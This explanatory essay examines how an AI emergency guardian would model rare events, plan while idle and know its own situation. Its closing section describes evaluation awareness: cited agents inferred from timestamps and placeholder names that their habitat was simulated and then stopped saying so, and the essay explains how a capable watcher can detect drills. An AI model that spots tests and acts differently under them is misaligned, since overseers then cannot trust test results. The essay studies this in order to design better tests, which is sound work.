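| 0.01 | 0.015 | 1.5 times | about 880 |
| 0.001 | 0.005 | 5 times | about 8,900 |
| 1 in 87,600 | 0.0005 | 44 times | about 780,000 |

The theorem guarantees a good estimate for an event as likely as a coin landing heads. For an event with a probability of 0.001, the error can be five times the probability, so an agent could treat the event as impossible and still meet the guarantee. The last row shows the pandemic guardian's emergency, at one hour in ten years. Only an agent that could reliably carry out goals with hundreds of thousands of steps would have to know the emergency's probability even roughly.

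In the proof's bets, an event with a probability of 0.001 has a 95% chance of never happening in 50 tries, so an ideal agent bets on "never". It would make the same bet for any probability below about 1.4%. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a limited horizon or an imperfect success rate may not need to learn unlikely transitions.

The theorem does not show that a generally capable agent knows about the rare events an emergency watcher exists for, though the agent may know more than its bets reveal. An AI system could be excellent at many everyday tasks, and so have an accurate model of everyday life, but still have a badly wrong model of engineered pandemics.

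Two of the theorem's assumptions also fit emergencies poorly. The first is that the agent can return to the same state again and again, as the bets require, but a society cannot return to its earlier state after a catastrophe kills most of its people. The second is that the probabilities stay fixed, but someone who designs a new pathogen changes what can happen next.

Richens and colleagues remark that an agent that must succeed without repeated attempts, perhaps because failure would kill it, needs to be competent from the start, and so needs its world model by then. They also note that where nobody can feasibly learn a domain's dynamics in advance, an agent will have to learn some of them by acting, and only as fast as events allow. A guardian that expects one emergency in ten years gets almost no practice, so most of what it knows about emergencies has to come from elsewhere, such as biology,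 historical records and simulations.

### Agents that look one step ahead

The bound fails at a depth of one, because n − 1 is zero. To find out whether this was only a weakness of their method, Richens and colleagues studied *myopic* agents, which pursue only goals that must come true immediately after their first action. Their second theorem shows that even a perfect myopic agent's choices need not reveal anything about the environment's probabilities.

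Suppose a machine has two buttons, neither of which affects the weather, and its goal is rain at the next step. Either button is optimal whether the chance of rain is 1% or 99%, so watching the machine choose reveals nothing about the weather. No method can therefore extract the probabilities from every optimal myopic agent. Such an agent might still contain a rich model, but its task does not require one.

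A fixed alarm is nearly myopic. Each hour it sounds or stays silent, and the correct output depends on what is happening in that hour. It doesn't need to predict what people will do when they hear it. The CUSUM guardian does need a model of how readings look with and without an outbreak, which its two bell curves provide, but it uses this model to recognise a situation, not to change it. Zhu draws a similar line between passive models, which learn regularities from observation, and action-conditioned models, which predict how the environment responds to what an agent does. An alarm can work with a very small passive model.

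### Random agents and hidden states

A real guardian would see only hospital records and sewage samples, not the true state of the world. It might also make some choices at random, such as when to wake a large model. Richens and colleagues' theorem didn't cover either case, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to both.

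Randomness makes the estimate worse but does not remove the need for knowledge. An agent that flips a coin between the two bets picks the better one half the time, so on these bets it has at least half the best possible chance of success while knowing nothing. Cifuentes therefore has to assume a failure rate below one half. His bound is also looser. With 50 tries and δ = 0.1, it is about 0.12 for a probability of 0.5 and about 0.037 for a probability of 0.001. The second figure is more than 36 times the probability itself, so rare events are even harder to estimate than before.

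He also found that the agent must be competent at far fewer goals than the original theorem assumed. Choices between two sequences of sub-goals are enough to recover the probabilities, at least for agents that don't randomise and can see the true state.

The result about hidden states is stranger because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the goals in the proof refer to the real states, and an agent can reach them by moving at random for long enough. The agent reasons only in the first step, when it decides which bet is more likely to succeed. It must know the probabilities to make that choice, but it may never find out whether it achieved its goal.

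Two changes to the set-up could undo this result, and both are realistic for a guardian. If the goals refer to observations instead of real states, even an optimal agent may not need to know the underlying dynamics. So a guardian meant to keep *reported* cases low may need to know less about disease than one meant to keep *actual* infections low, and the first guardian might meet its goal if testing stopped. A guardian also has little time in an outbreak, and Cifuentes also notes that the theorem might become false if agents lost credit for taking a long time, since random wandering would no longer be optimal.

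### Why an emergency calls for causal knowledge

The theorems of 2025 and 2026 concern new goals in a familiar environment. An emergency guardian instead keeps the same goal for years, and then its environment changes. Richens and Everitt proved a theorem about this case in 2024. According to Richens and colleagues, it shows that an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model, which represents what causes what and not merely what tends to occur together.

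Suppose pharmacies sell more fever medicine whenever more people are ill. In ordinary winters, a guardian can estimate infections from sales without knowing which causes the other. Then an outbreak begins, the government rations the medicine, and sales fall. A guardian that has learned only that low sales go with low infections concludes that the outbreak is fading, whereas one that knows infections drive sales can work out that rationing is holding sales down, and stop relying on the sales figures.

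Richens and colleagues give a more abstract example, in which one variable causes another. An agent that knows the joint probabilities of their next values can plan perfectly well in that environment, but it can almost never tell from those probabilities which variable is the cause. They conclude that an agent needs strictly more knowledge to adapt to new environments than to pursue new goals in the same environment.

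Emergencies disturb many of these links at once. Frightened people stay at home, hospitals stop recording minor cases, and laboratories run out of test kits. The guardian's own interventions also disturb the links. If it closes the schools, reports of pupils off sick drop to zero the next day, and it must not conclude that fewer pupils are ill.

The 2024 theorem, however, applies to agents that cope with a wide range of changes, and a guardian may need to cope with only a few. The guardian's designers could anticipate rationing and school closures and program a correction for each. This will work less well as emergencies become more varied and unexpected, which strengthens the case that the guardian needs a general causal model. Like the later theorems, this one holds in only one direction. It shows that an agent that adapts well must have causal knowledge, but it doesn't help a designer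 find out in advance whether a particular guardian will adapt well.

### Three jobs

Conant and Ashby distinguished two kinds of regulation, which help explain why some guardians need to know more than others. A cow's brain contains a centre that makes the body produce more heat when the blood cools. This is *error-controlled* regulation, which begins only after something has gone wrong. Usually, though, the cow's skin senses cold air first, and its body responds before the blood cools. Conant and Ashby called this *cause-controlled* regulation and considered it superior because it can in principle prevent the error. A guardian that acts on causes has to know what leads to what, and the earlier in the chain of causes it acts, the more it has to know.

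| Job | What the system must be able to do | What it can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Sound a fixed alarm | recognise the readings that an emergency produces | predicting the effects of any action |
| Choose among responses | predict what each response would do, under conditions that may be new | understanding hostile intentions, if the emergency is natural |
| Prevent deliberate acts | infer what people intend, and predict how they will react to the guardian | very little |

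A fixed alarm needs little built-in knowledge of the world because its designers have already decided which measurements matter and what an outbreak would look like in them. A smoke alarm, for example, relies only on the fact that smoke scatters light.

Choosing a response is harder because the guardian has to compare futures that will mostly never happen. Imagine that 1,000 people are infected, the number doubles every three days, and a vaccine will be ready in 90 days. With no other action, there would be time for 30 doublings, more than enough to infect everyone on Earth. Suppose travel and school closures start to work after six days, when 4,000 people are infected, and slow the doubling time to 12 days. About 512,000 people will then be infected when the vaccine arrives. If the closures slow the doubling time only to six days, the figure is about 66 million. This arithmetic ignores recoveries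 and the shrinking number of people left to infect. If the guardian expects a doubling time of 12 days and it turns out to be six, its forecast of infections will be too low by a factor of 128. Richens and colleagues make the more general point that errors compound over time, so planning over longer sequences needs a more accurate model.

Designers can avoid some of this by preparing a list of responses in advance. The guardian then only has to decide which entry applies, and the world model is needed only for the simulations that the designers ran years earlier. For influenza or cholera, such a list might be very good. The guardian could also call for help, as the maintenance robot can by fetching an engineer. A guardian that always calls the health authorities only has to sound an alarm, provided that they answer and have time to act.

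Preventing deliberate acts demands the most understanding. A laboratory that buys a DNA synthesiser and growth medium may be making a vaccine or a weapon, so the guardian has to infer what the staff intend from their training, messages, funding and later actions. Legitimate laboratories vastly outnumber weapons programmes, so even if the guardian infers intent well, most of the people it suspects will be innocent.

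People also react to being watched, unlike the pheasant in Conant and Ashby's example, which varies its flight but hasn't studied the hunter. Smugglers who learn that certain purchases lead to an inspection will buy something else, and the patterns the guardian has learned will stop holding because it acted on them. The theorems of 2025 and 2026 assume fixed probabilities, which this breaks, so neither settles how much a guardian needs to know about its opponents. The job itself requires such knowledge. To deter an invasion with a warning, as Neyman's night watchman would, the system must predict what a government will believe about the watchman's strength and resolve, so it also needs some knowledge of itself.

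Some deliberate acts are easier to recognise. Simple detectors can find the intense heat of a missile launch or the ground shaking from a nuclear test without judging anyone's intentions, but only at a late stage. To stop a missile before launch, a guardian would still have to judge intentions.

### Narrow detectors or general understanding

These differences lead people to disagree about how to build a guardian. Some would use a collection of narrow detectors without general intelligence, each trained to find one dangerous activity. Others think a guardian against open-ended threats needs to understand the world about as broadly as the people it guards against.

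Narrow detectors have advantages besides simplicity. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, meaning that a machine that keeps looking and reacting can behave intelligently without an internal representation. Likewise, a guardian that checks often enough can measure an outbreak instead of predicting it. This suits hazards that develop slowly compared with the response and allow early mistakes to be corrected. If a narrow detector's task is small enough, engineers can also test it on most of the situations it will face.

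General knowledge is also a hazard. Richens and colleagues observe that an agent with an accurate world model can use it to find good ways to pursue any well-defined objective. A guardian that understands how to stop an engineered pandemic probably also understands a good deal about how to start one. If its goals are wrong, or somebody steals it, that knowledge is equally useful for the new purpose. A detector for one family of viruses carries less of this risk because it is nearly useless for anything else.

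False alarms add up when a system has many detectors. If 100 independent detectors each gave one false alarm in ten years, the guardian would have ten a year. Making each detector 100 times stricter would bring the total back to about one a decade, and for a strong signal it would lengthen the delay only from 23 hours to 32.

The serious weakness is the threat that nobody put on the list. Detectors for known viruses won't find a weapon that works by another route, and an attacker can choose the route after learning what the detectors cover. Natural outbreaks aren't designed to evade detection, so a list that is good enough for them may be very poor against people. The case for general understanding is strong for deliberate threats because the attacker is free to choose. That case doesn't rest on the theorems, whose guarantees are weakest for rare events and don't cover opponents who adapt.

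General understanding would not completely close the gap either. A broad model learned from ordinary life may be wrong about extraordinary events, as the error bound allows, and a guardian could know a great deal and still fail to imagine a new weapon. But unlike a detector trained on known weapons, it would at least have a chance of noticing that a laboratory's purchases made no sense for its stated work.

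A builder could try to get some of both by having the system learn what normal life looks like and report any large departure from it. The system would need a broad model of the world, but not knowledge of what interventions would achieve. It could flag a weapon that nobody had thought of, but it would also flag festivals, strikes and new laboratory software, so somebody would have to work out which departures were dangerous. If people do that work, the most dangerous knowledge can stay outside the machine. They would have days to investigate an odd result in a sewage sample, but only minutes to assess a missile. For missiles, the designers would therefore have to either settle the response beforehand or trust the machine to understand enough to choose one.

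## Does it plan while it waits?

Whether an emergency-only system plans while it waits depends on which of three designs it uses. Its designers can compute the plan in advance and store it, so that the running system only looks it up. The system can make a new plan at every step and discard it if nothing happens. Or it can leave all planning until the trigger fires, which might work if it has days to respond but can't if it has only minutes.

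Wertheim and Brafman (2025), in *Model-Based AI planning and Execution Systems for Robotics*, compare stored plans with plans made on the spot. A stored sequence of actions rarely works for a robot because it depends on the world behaving exactly as predicted. A stored policy, with an entry for each thing the robot might observe, allows for surprises but is often too large to compute. A robot that plans at every step avoids both problems, but has to choose each action within the time available.

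Aircraft safety systems use all three arrangements. They are far simpler than a guardian for society, but they stay silent on most flights, and engineers have measured how well they work.

### Plans stored before take-off

Airliners carry a collision avoidance system as a last safeguard, in case flight rules and air traffic control both fail to keep two aircraft apart. In the final minute before a possible collision, it can issue a *resolution advisory*, an instruction to the pilots to climb, descend or hold a certain vertical speed. The system in wide use since the 1990s is TCAS, and its successor is ACAS X. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, explain how engineers prepare the responses of ACAS X beforehand:

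1. They describe an encounter by five quantities: the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the time until the two are no longer horizontally separated, and the advisory already in force.
2. They assign a very large cost to a collision, and small costs to issuing an advisory, strengthening it or reversing it.
3. A program starts at the moment of possible collision and works backwards. For each state s and action a, it adds the immediate cost c to the average cost of what could follow, assuming the best choice at every later step.

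In symbols, the cost of an action is

Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min Q(s′, a′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and the minimum over the actions a′ available there. The probabilities allow for slow pilots and for an intruder that speeds up or turns unexpectedly. The result is a table that gives a cost for every action in every modelled state.

*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes a version for which this computation took about ten minutes on a desktop computer and produced about 300 megabytes of data. The encounters could unfold in more ways than there are particles in the universe, but working backwards avoids listing them one by one.

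In flight, the system estimates the positions of both aircraft once a second. Because its sensors are imperfect, it considers several possible states, averages each action's scores from the table across them, and picks the action with the best average. "No advisory" is one of the actions, so the system compares it with the alternatives every second. On board, the system only looks up results that were computed in advance. FlightGlobal describes ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft, as continually assessing millions of possible future states, which fits how engineers made the table better than what the system does in flight.

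In simulations, the stored plans led to far fewer alerts. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports that over the same 293,101 encounters, TCAS issued 252,656 alerts and ACAS X issued 121,267, or 52% fewer. EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) used simulated close encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours and found about 60% fewer resolution advisories. The safety benefit was 16% to 24% greater than with TCAS when pilots followed their advisories, and about 47% greater when one pilot did not.

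In EUROCONTROL's simulations, the new system issued advisories in 85% of very close encounters, against 97% for TCAS. In all the encounters where the new system issued no advisory, the aircraft converged very slowly, and EUROCONTROL found no loss of safety from these cases. TCAS was slightly more effective between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft had a collision avoidance system.

Almost all of this evidence comes from simulation. Engineers also flew 279 scripted encounters and ran a nine-month trial in ordinary operations, but building a safety record in service will take much longer. Airliners and other transport jets now have about one mid-air collision per 650 million flight hours, which is too few to compare two good systems.

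A stored plan also depends on what its designers thought to model. The 2012 prototype issued 38% more advisories than TCAS when aircraft approached parallel runways side by side, because the engineers had left such approaches out of the model. They could correct this by changing the model and computing a new table, which is much easier than revising a plan during a catastrophe.

The pandemic guardian's plans would be hard to store this way. If its table covered only six more quantities than ACAS X's, such as hospital capacity and vaccine stocks, with ten levels each, it would be a million times larger, growing from 300 megabytes to 300 terabytes. Six more quantities would surely be too few. A shorter list of prepared responses is feasible, but each entry would have to cover many different outbreaks.

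### A plan renewed at every moment

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they have blacked out, lost their sense of direction or fixed their attention on a target. The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes over the controls to prevent this. The system continuously compares the aircraft's predicted flight path with a profile of the terrain below, according to Thuloweit in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*. As soon as the predicted path touches the terrain profile, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g, or five times the force of gravity, until the aircraft is clear.

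Auto GCAS has to include the escape in its prediction, because a diving jet needs height to pull out and a system that waited until just before impact would act too late. Throughout a normal flight, it therefore keeps calculating where an escape from the jet's present position would lead. It plans only in a narrow sense, because it always uses the same manoeuvre, a roll and a pull, and varies when it starts.

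Pilots often fly low on purpose, and an early recovery would ruin a training run or an attack. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* ranks preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft. That order makes sense if pilots would stop using a system that kept interrupting them. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* notes that pilots can override the system.

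Air & Space Forces Magazine reports about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 hours of test flying, or 11 an hour. Activations in service are much rarer. In *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*, Wetsig counts 10 aircraft and 11 pilots saved between 2014 and July 2020. Lockheed Martin says more than 600 F-16s have the system. If 600 had flown with it for that whole period, the rate would be about one save per 350 aircraft-years. The true rate is probably higher, because the Air Force fitted the system gradually.

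One of those saved was a student who lost consciousness during a combat manoeuvre. When he came round, his instructor was telling him to recover. He began to pull up, but Auto GCAS had already started the recovery.

Other totals vary with the date of the count. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, a page from the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved, while Lockheed Martin lists 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. AFRL also claims that the system can prevent 98% of such crashes. Both organisations helped to develop the system. Their counts are good evidence that the escape works, but neither organisation gives the number of times the system took control unnecessarily.

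A pandemic guardian would do the equivalent by predicting every hour how an intervention would go if it began now, and discarding nearly all the predictions. Like Goertzel's Nanny, it would weigh its responses even when there was no emergency.

### Planning only after the trigger

TCAS, the older airliner system, plans a manoeuvre only after a resolution advisory is triggered. It extends the paths of both aircraft in straight lines at their present speeds, and triggers an advisory if the projected miss distance and the time to closest approach both fall below set limits. It then models a standard climb and a standard descent, each with a five-second delay for the pilot to react, and chooses the direction that leaves more vertical separation. Finally, it selects the gentlest advisory that keeps the aircraft far enough apart.

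Katz and colleagues cite estimates that TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft carries it, and about 62 when both carry it and their pilots follow its instructions. Planning after the trigger can therefore work well, at least when there are few manoeuvres to compare and comparing them takes very little time.

One of the worst failures of TCAS came from the assumptions in its plan. Over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, it told one crew to climb and the other to descend. The first crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend instead, and the aircraft collided. Kochenderfer and colleagues say that reversing the other crew's advisory would have prevented the collision, but the logic did not allow it. Engineers later added a fix for that situation. ACAS X handles the problem more generally, because its table has entries for when an aircraft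 has not moved as instructed.

Waiting for an emergency before planning does more harm when the plan is difficult. If infections double every three days and the pandemic guardian needs six days to compare responses, the outbreak is four times as large by the time it acts. But waiting also lets the planner stay off between emergencies, which would reassure people who worry about what a powerful planner might do during ten idle years.

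Another drawback of considering a response only after the trigger fires is that the quality of that response can't affect when the trigger fires.

### When the right time to act depends on the plan

Kochenderfer and colleagues found that, in the ACAS X table, the best action when an intruder is at nearly the same altitude is sometimes to stay silent a little longer. The intruder may drift above or below, and an early advisory could send the pilots the wrong way. The finding surprised people who had worked for years on TCAS, which has no such delay.

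*Optimal stopping* is the branch of mathematics that deals with when to stop observing and act. Suppose the pandemic guardian estimates a 20% chance that an outbreak is real. An intervention counts as a loss of 10, and a catastrophe as a loss of 100. If the guardian acts now, it has a 90% chance of stopping a real outbreak. If it waits an hour, a laboratory result will show whether the outbreak is real, and it will intervene only if necessary. But the later intervention is less likely to succeed.

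Let p be the probability of an emergency, C the cost of intervening and L the cost of a catastrophe. Let s be the chance that an immediate response works and q the chance that a later one does. The expected costs are:

acting now = C + p(1 − s)L = 10 + 0.2 × 0.1 × 100 = 12

waiting = p[C + (1 − q)L] = 0.2 × [10 + (1 − q) × 100]

If the later response works 70% of the time, waiting has an expected loss of 8, so the guardian should stay silent. If it works only 30% of the time, the expected loss is 16, and the guardian should act at once. The two options are equal at 50%. The evidence of an outbreak is the same in each case, and the laboratory result is equally informative, so the choice depends on how well a plan that nobody has carried out would work an hour from now.

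A trigger based only on the probability doesn't account for the benefit of waiting. Never intervening has an expected loss of 0.2 × 100 = 20, so acting now is better than never acting. The same is true at any probability above about 11%, so a designer who compared only those two options would set the threshold there. The trigger would then fire at 20%, even when waiting would have an expected loss a third lower than acting now.

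Rearranging the formulas gives the condition for waiting:

s − q < (1 − p)C / (pL).

The left side is the effectiveness the response loses during the hour. The right side is the largest loss worth accepting, and it shrinks quickly as an emergency becomes more likely.

| Probability of an emergency | Waiting is better if the later response works more than |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0% of the time |
| 20% | 50% |
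| 50% | 80% |
| 80% | 87.5% |

If the guardian estimates that its later response would work 70% of the time and the true rate is 30%, it waits, and its expected loss is 16 instead of 12. If it estimates 30% and the true rate is 70%, it acts now, and its expected loss is 12 instead of 8. Even excellent detection of outbreaks would not correct either error, because in both cases the guardian has misjudged its own abilities.

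The guardian doesn't necessarily have to work this out while it waits. Its designers could calculate the 50% figure in advance, decide which responses meet it, and program a simple rule such as "wait for the laboratory unless the hospitals are already full". The engineers of ACAS X did essentially this. Whether the guardian is right to stay silent still depends on an estimate of how a response would go. That estimate can come from a table, from the designers or from a planner running in the background, but the designers can supply it only for situations they foresaw.

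The method of planning also matters. Some robots plan as if the most likely state of the world were certain, then plan again when something unexpected happens. Wertheim and Brafman point out that this method gives a planner no reason to seek information. At a 20% chance of an outbreak, it would assume there was none and would not order the laboratory test. To judge whether the hour's wait is worthwhile, a guardian has to consider both possibilities at once.

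Auto GCAS can wait until the last instant because its escape manoeuvre works until a fairly sharp deadline, which can be calculated from the terrain map and the aircraft's performance. A pandemic response probably loses effectiveness gradually, and nobody has practised one 1,600 times, so the designers of a pandemic system would be much less sure of both s and q.

ACAS X also stays silent when an alert would come too late to help. In a simplified example from Kochenderfer and colleagues, pilots take exactly five seconds to respond, so the table recommends no advisory when less than five seconds remain. A pandemic guardian's silence could likewise mean that it had found an outbreak but expected its intervention to fail.

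### Plans that training produced

Engineers chose where to put the planning in all of these aircraft systems, but a guardian built from a trained neural network might plan without anyone deciding that it should. This would be *latent planning*, in which a system works out or stores courses of action that it does not carry out. The theorems on world models don't settle whether this happens, because they concern what an observer can extract from an agent's choices. Researchers have to examine the network itself to find out.

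Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did this in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* with an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid with walls. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The agent was *model-free*, meaning its designers gave it no explicit model for predicting the results of its moves. It learned by trial and error over 250 million steps.

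Bush and colleagues guessed that if the agent planned, it would represent, for each square, the direction from which it would next step there and the direction in which it would next push a box away. To check, they used *linear probes*, simple classifiers that try to predict such facts from a network's internal activity. They trained the probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 more. The probes predicted the agent's later moves far better than similar probes that received only the board. When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed routes from boxes to targets. In some games, a short route appeared first, and a longer one replaced it because a wall blocked the way.

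A probe could pick up a pattern that has no effect on the agent's behaviour. To rule this out, Bush and colleagues altered the internal activity. They designed levels with a short solution, which the agent normally took, and a longer one. Then they added the pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level the long way. For comparison, they repeated it with patterns from untrained probes. The network has three layers, and they tried each one on 200 levels of each type:

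| What took the long route | Patterns used | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | from trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| The agent | from untrained probes | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| A box | from trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| A box | from untrained probes | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Results varied widely among the untrained probes, but the gap is large in most columns. The agent's internal routes influence where it goes.

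The result most relevant to a guardian is that the agent improved its plan while it was held still. Bush and colleagues kept it in place for the first five steps of each of 1,000 games. The board did not change, but the network kept running, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation. Over those rounds, the routes that the probes decoded became better predictions of what the agent went on to do.

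Language models also provide evidence of planning. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its internal activity already represented "rabbit", the word that would end it. When the researchers suppressed that activity, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted a representation of "green" instead, it wrote a line that led up to "green". The model had chosen the last word in advance and written the rest of the line to fit it.

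Other models plan ahead less, or not at all. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani and colleagues (2025) gave the same rhyming task to Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and found that it improvised its rhyme instead of choosing it in advance. On programming problems, it sometimes planned and sometimes improvised. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. Larger models planned more often, but even they seldom planned far ahead in rhyming couplets.

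### From a puzzle to a decade of watching

These experiments show that a network can learn to plan without an explicit planner, and can do so while taking no outward action. They are weak evidence that a monitoring system would form plans lasting months or years.

The plans they found were short, lasting only until the end of a Sokoban puzzle or a rhyming line. The Sokoban agent also saw the whole board, and its moves had predictable results. The pandemic guardian would have scattered data and no reliable way to predict how millions of people would react. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a second game and in another type of network, but say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

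Whether a system plans while it waits also depends on what its training rewards. Sokoban rewards planning in almost every game, because an agent that doesn't look ahead gets boxes stuck. A watcher rewarded only for accurate probabilities of an outbreak gains nothing from working out how to close the airports. If training instead scores the whole system on how many people survive simulated pandemics, preparing a plan before an outbreak could improve its score. A system trained the second way seems much more likely to plan while it waits, although no experiment has compared the two.

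Failing to find a plan would not settle whether the system plans, either. The probes worked because Bush and colleagues guessed correctly which two facts about each square the agent would represent. Nobody knows the equivalent facts for a guardian's plan for a pandemic, and a probe for the wrong ones could miss plans that the network does contain.

The five-step pause suggests a test that doesn't depend on such a guess. Designers could run the guardian in simulation, show it the first signs of an outbreak, and hold it at the null action for between a minute and a day with no new data, then release it and score its response. If it responded better after longer pauses, it must have used the time to prepare. A guardian that only looks up its responses in a table would do no better after a day than after a minute.

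## What does it know about itself and its own situation?

The pause test assumes that the guardian treats a simulated outbreak as it would a real one. If it can tell them apart, a good score in simulation is weak evidence of how it would act in a real emergency. Its ability to tell them apart depends on its *situational awareness*, its knowledge of itself and its surroundings.

The term "situational awareness" comes from the study of human operators. According to IEEE's *Situational Awareness*, the human factors researcher Mica Endsley defined it in 1995 as perceiving the things around you, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will happen to them next. For example, a pilot perceives another aircraft on a display, comprehends that it is on a converging course, and projects that the two aircraft will meet in 40 seconds.

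Every watcher has to perceive and comprehend. The pandemic guardian perceives by taking in hospital admissions data and comprehends by using it to estimate the probability that an outbreak has begun. Whether a watcher also has to project what will happen next depends on its trigger. A CUSUM detector makes no forecast, but Neyman's night watchman must, because it responds to invasions that have not started.

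Endsley's levels concern the operator's surroundings. For AI systems, researchers also include knowledge that they could assume a pilot has. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a 2023 definition by Berglund and colleagues, which says a model is situationally aware if it knows that it is a model and can recognise whether it is in testing or in real use. The ability to recognise tests is called *evaluation awareness*.

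### Self-knowledge that the job may require

A guardian has to tell whether the world has changed or a sensor has failed. In the first section, three startling readings in a row raised the probability of a pandemic to about 92%, assuming the readings were independent. Suppose a startling reading appears in one hour in ten during a pandemic and one hour in 1,000 in normal times, and the data feed has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being stuck on that reading. A pandemic would produce three in a row about one time in 1,000, and a stuck feed is just as likely to produce them. The three readings then only double the odds of a pandemic, which leaves its probability at about 1 in 44,000.

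A separate monitor could catch the fault by comparing the feed with those from other laboratories, and pass the watcher a number for how reliable the feed is. The watcher has to use that number but doesn't need a model of how the sensors work. The separation isn't perfect, because an outbreak can itself silence a laboratory by making the staff ill, so a monitor that dropped silent laboratories would throw away evidence of the outbreak.

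The guardian also has to allow for its own effect on the readings, as with the school closures in section three. A public warning could send worried people to hospital, and the rise in admissions could then seem to confirm the warning. The part that acts can log its actions and another component can estimate their effects, but the correction has to reach the watcher, which holds the estimate that needs correcting.

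Knowledge of what the system is allowed to do and what it is able to do is easier to store separately. A watcher that only reports a probability needs neither kind of knowledge. The part that chooses responses needs to know how well each one would work now and later, but an up-to-date inventory of factories and vaccine stocks could supply most of that information. A separate system can check permission, as in Neyman's variant, where one system verifies that another's decision is within the watchman's remit.

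Finally, somebody has to know whether an alarm is a drill. That can be the health official who controls the switch to the vaccine factories, who can leave the factories disconnected during an exercise. The watcher doesn't need to know, and the drill is a better test if it doesn't. A smoke alarm, for example, works the same way whether the particles come from a fire or a can of test spray.

A guardian made of separate parts could therefore have a watcher that knows almost nothing about itself. This is harder to arrange if the watcher is a large language model, because such models learn from text that includes a lot about AI systems and how people test them.

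### Why a better watcher tends to expose drills

A watcher must assign a high probability to real emergencies and a low one to anything that merely resembles them, such as a bad week of influenza. Drills also resemble emergencies, so any clue that separates them from real outbreaks can make the watcher more accurate. Making the watcher more discriminating will therefore tend to make it better at recognising drills.

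A perfect monitoring system would fail every drill it could recognise. In a simulated outbreak, for example, it would correctly report that nobody was ill. Its designers could not use that result to tell it apart from a system that misses real outbreaks.

*Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026) describes AI agents that looked after the crew of a simulated space habitat. In early experiments the agents inferred that the habitat was not real because sensor timestamps counted up from zero, crew members had placeholder names, and two readings within one watch carried the same timestamp. One agent identified the simulation software by its sensor names. The simulation had other defects, such as crew members who briefly vanished from their compartments. After the researchers corrected these faults, the agents stopped mentioning a simulation in their reports. The researchers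 acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee the agents believed the habitat was real.

Many of those clues were inconsistencies that a good watcher should catch. A repeated timestamp might mean a simulation or a broken sensor, so a watcher that ignored it would be worse at its job.

The argument has limits, which a simple case makes precise. Suppose that drills and real outbreaks are equally common, and that the drill's hourly numbers have the same spread as a real outbreak's but are off by δ standard deviations on average. After n independent readings, the best possible watcher labels the event correctly with probability

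Φ(δ√n / 2),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If δ is a quarter, the watcher is right 55% of the time after one reading, 62% after six hours and 95% after a week. A flaw too small to notice in a short drill gives a long one away.

If the inputs match exactly, δ is zero and the guardian can only guess, however intelligent it is and however long the drill lasts. Designers can easily achieve an exact match if the guardian receives only one number an hour, because they have only that number to fake. A guardian with broad surveillance, which section two favoured for detecting faint threats, could compare the hospital data with pharmacy sales, sewage samples and the news, so the designers would have to fake them all consistently. They also have no recording of an engineered pandemic to copy.

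The argument can also fail because some improvements in discrimination don't help the watcher recognise drills. A watcher that gets better at telling an engineered virus from influenza by its genetic sequence is no better at spotting a drill that includes a convincing sequence. Designers can also train the watcher on simulated outbreaks labelled as real, so that its score drops if it uses clues that an outbreak is simulated. This removes the incentive to act on those clues, though the network may still detect them.

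Even if drills look exactly like real emergencies, how often they happen is a clue that designers can't fake. With four drills a year and one real outbreak in ten years, there are 40 drills for every real outbreak. A system given these rates, and data that fit a drill and an outbreak equally well, would put the chance of a real outbreak at 1 in 41, or about 2.4%. If a missed pandemic is nineteen times as bad as a false trigger, the threshold for acting is 5%, so the system would not act.

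However, such a guardian shouldn't apply that threshold, which is based on a false trigger doing harm. Responding to a drill does almost no harm if the factories are disconnected, so if the only possibilities are a drill and an outbreak, the guardian should respond even at 2.4%. This reasoning is dangerous if the guardian mistakes real life for a simulation, because it would then expect its interventions to do no harm.

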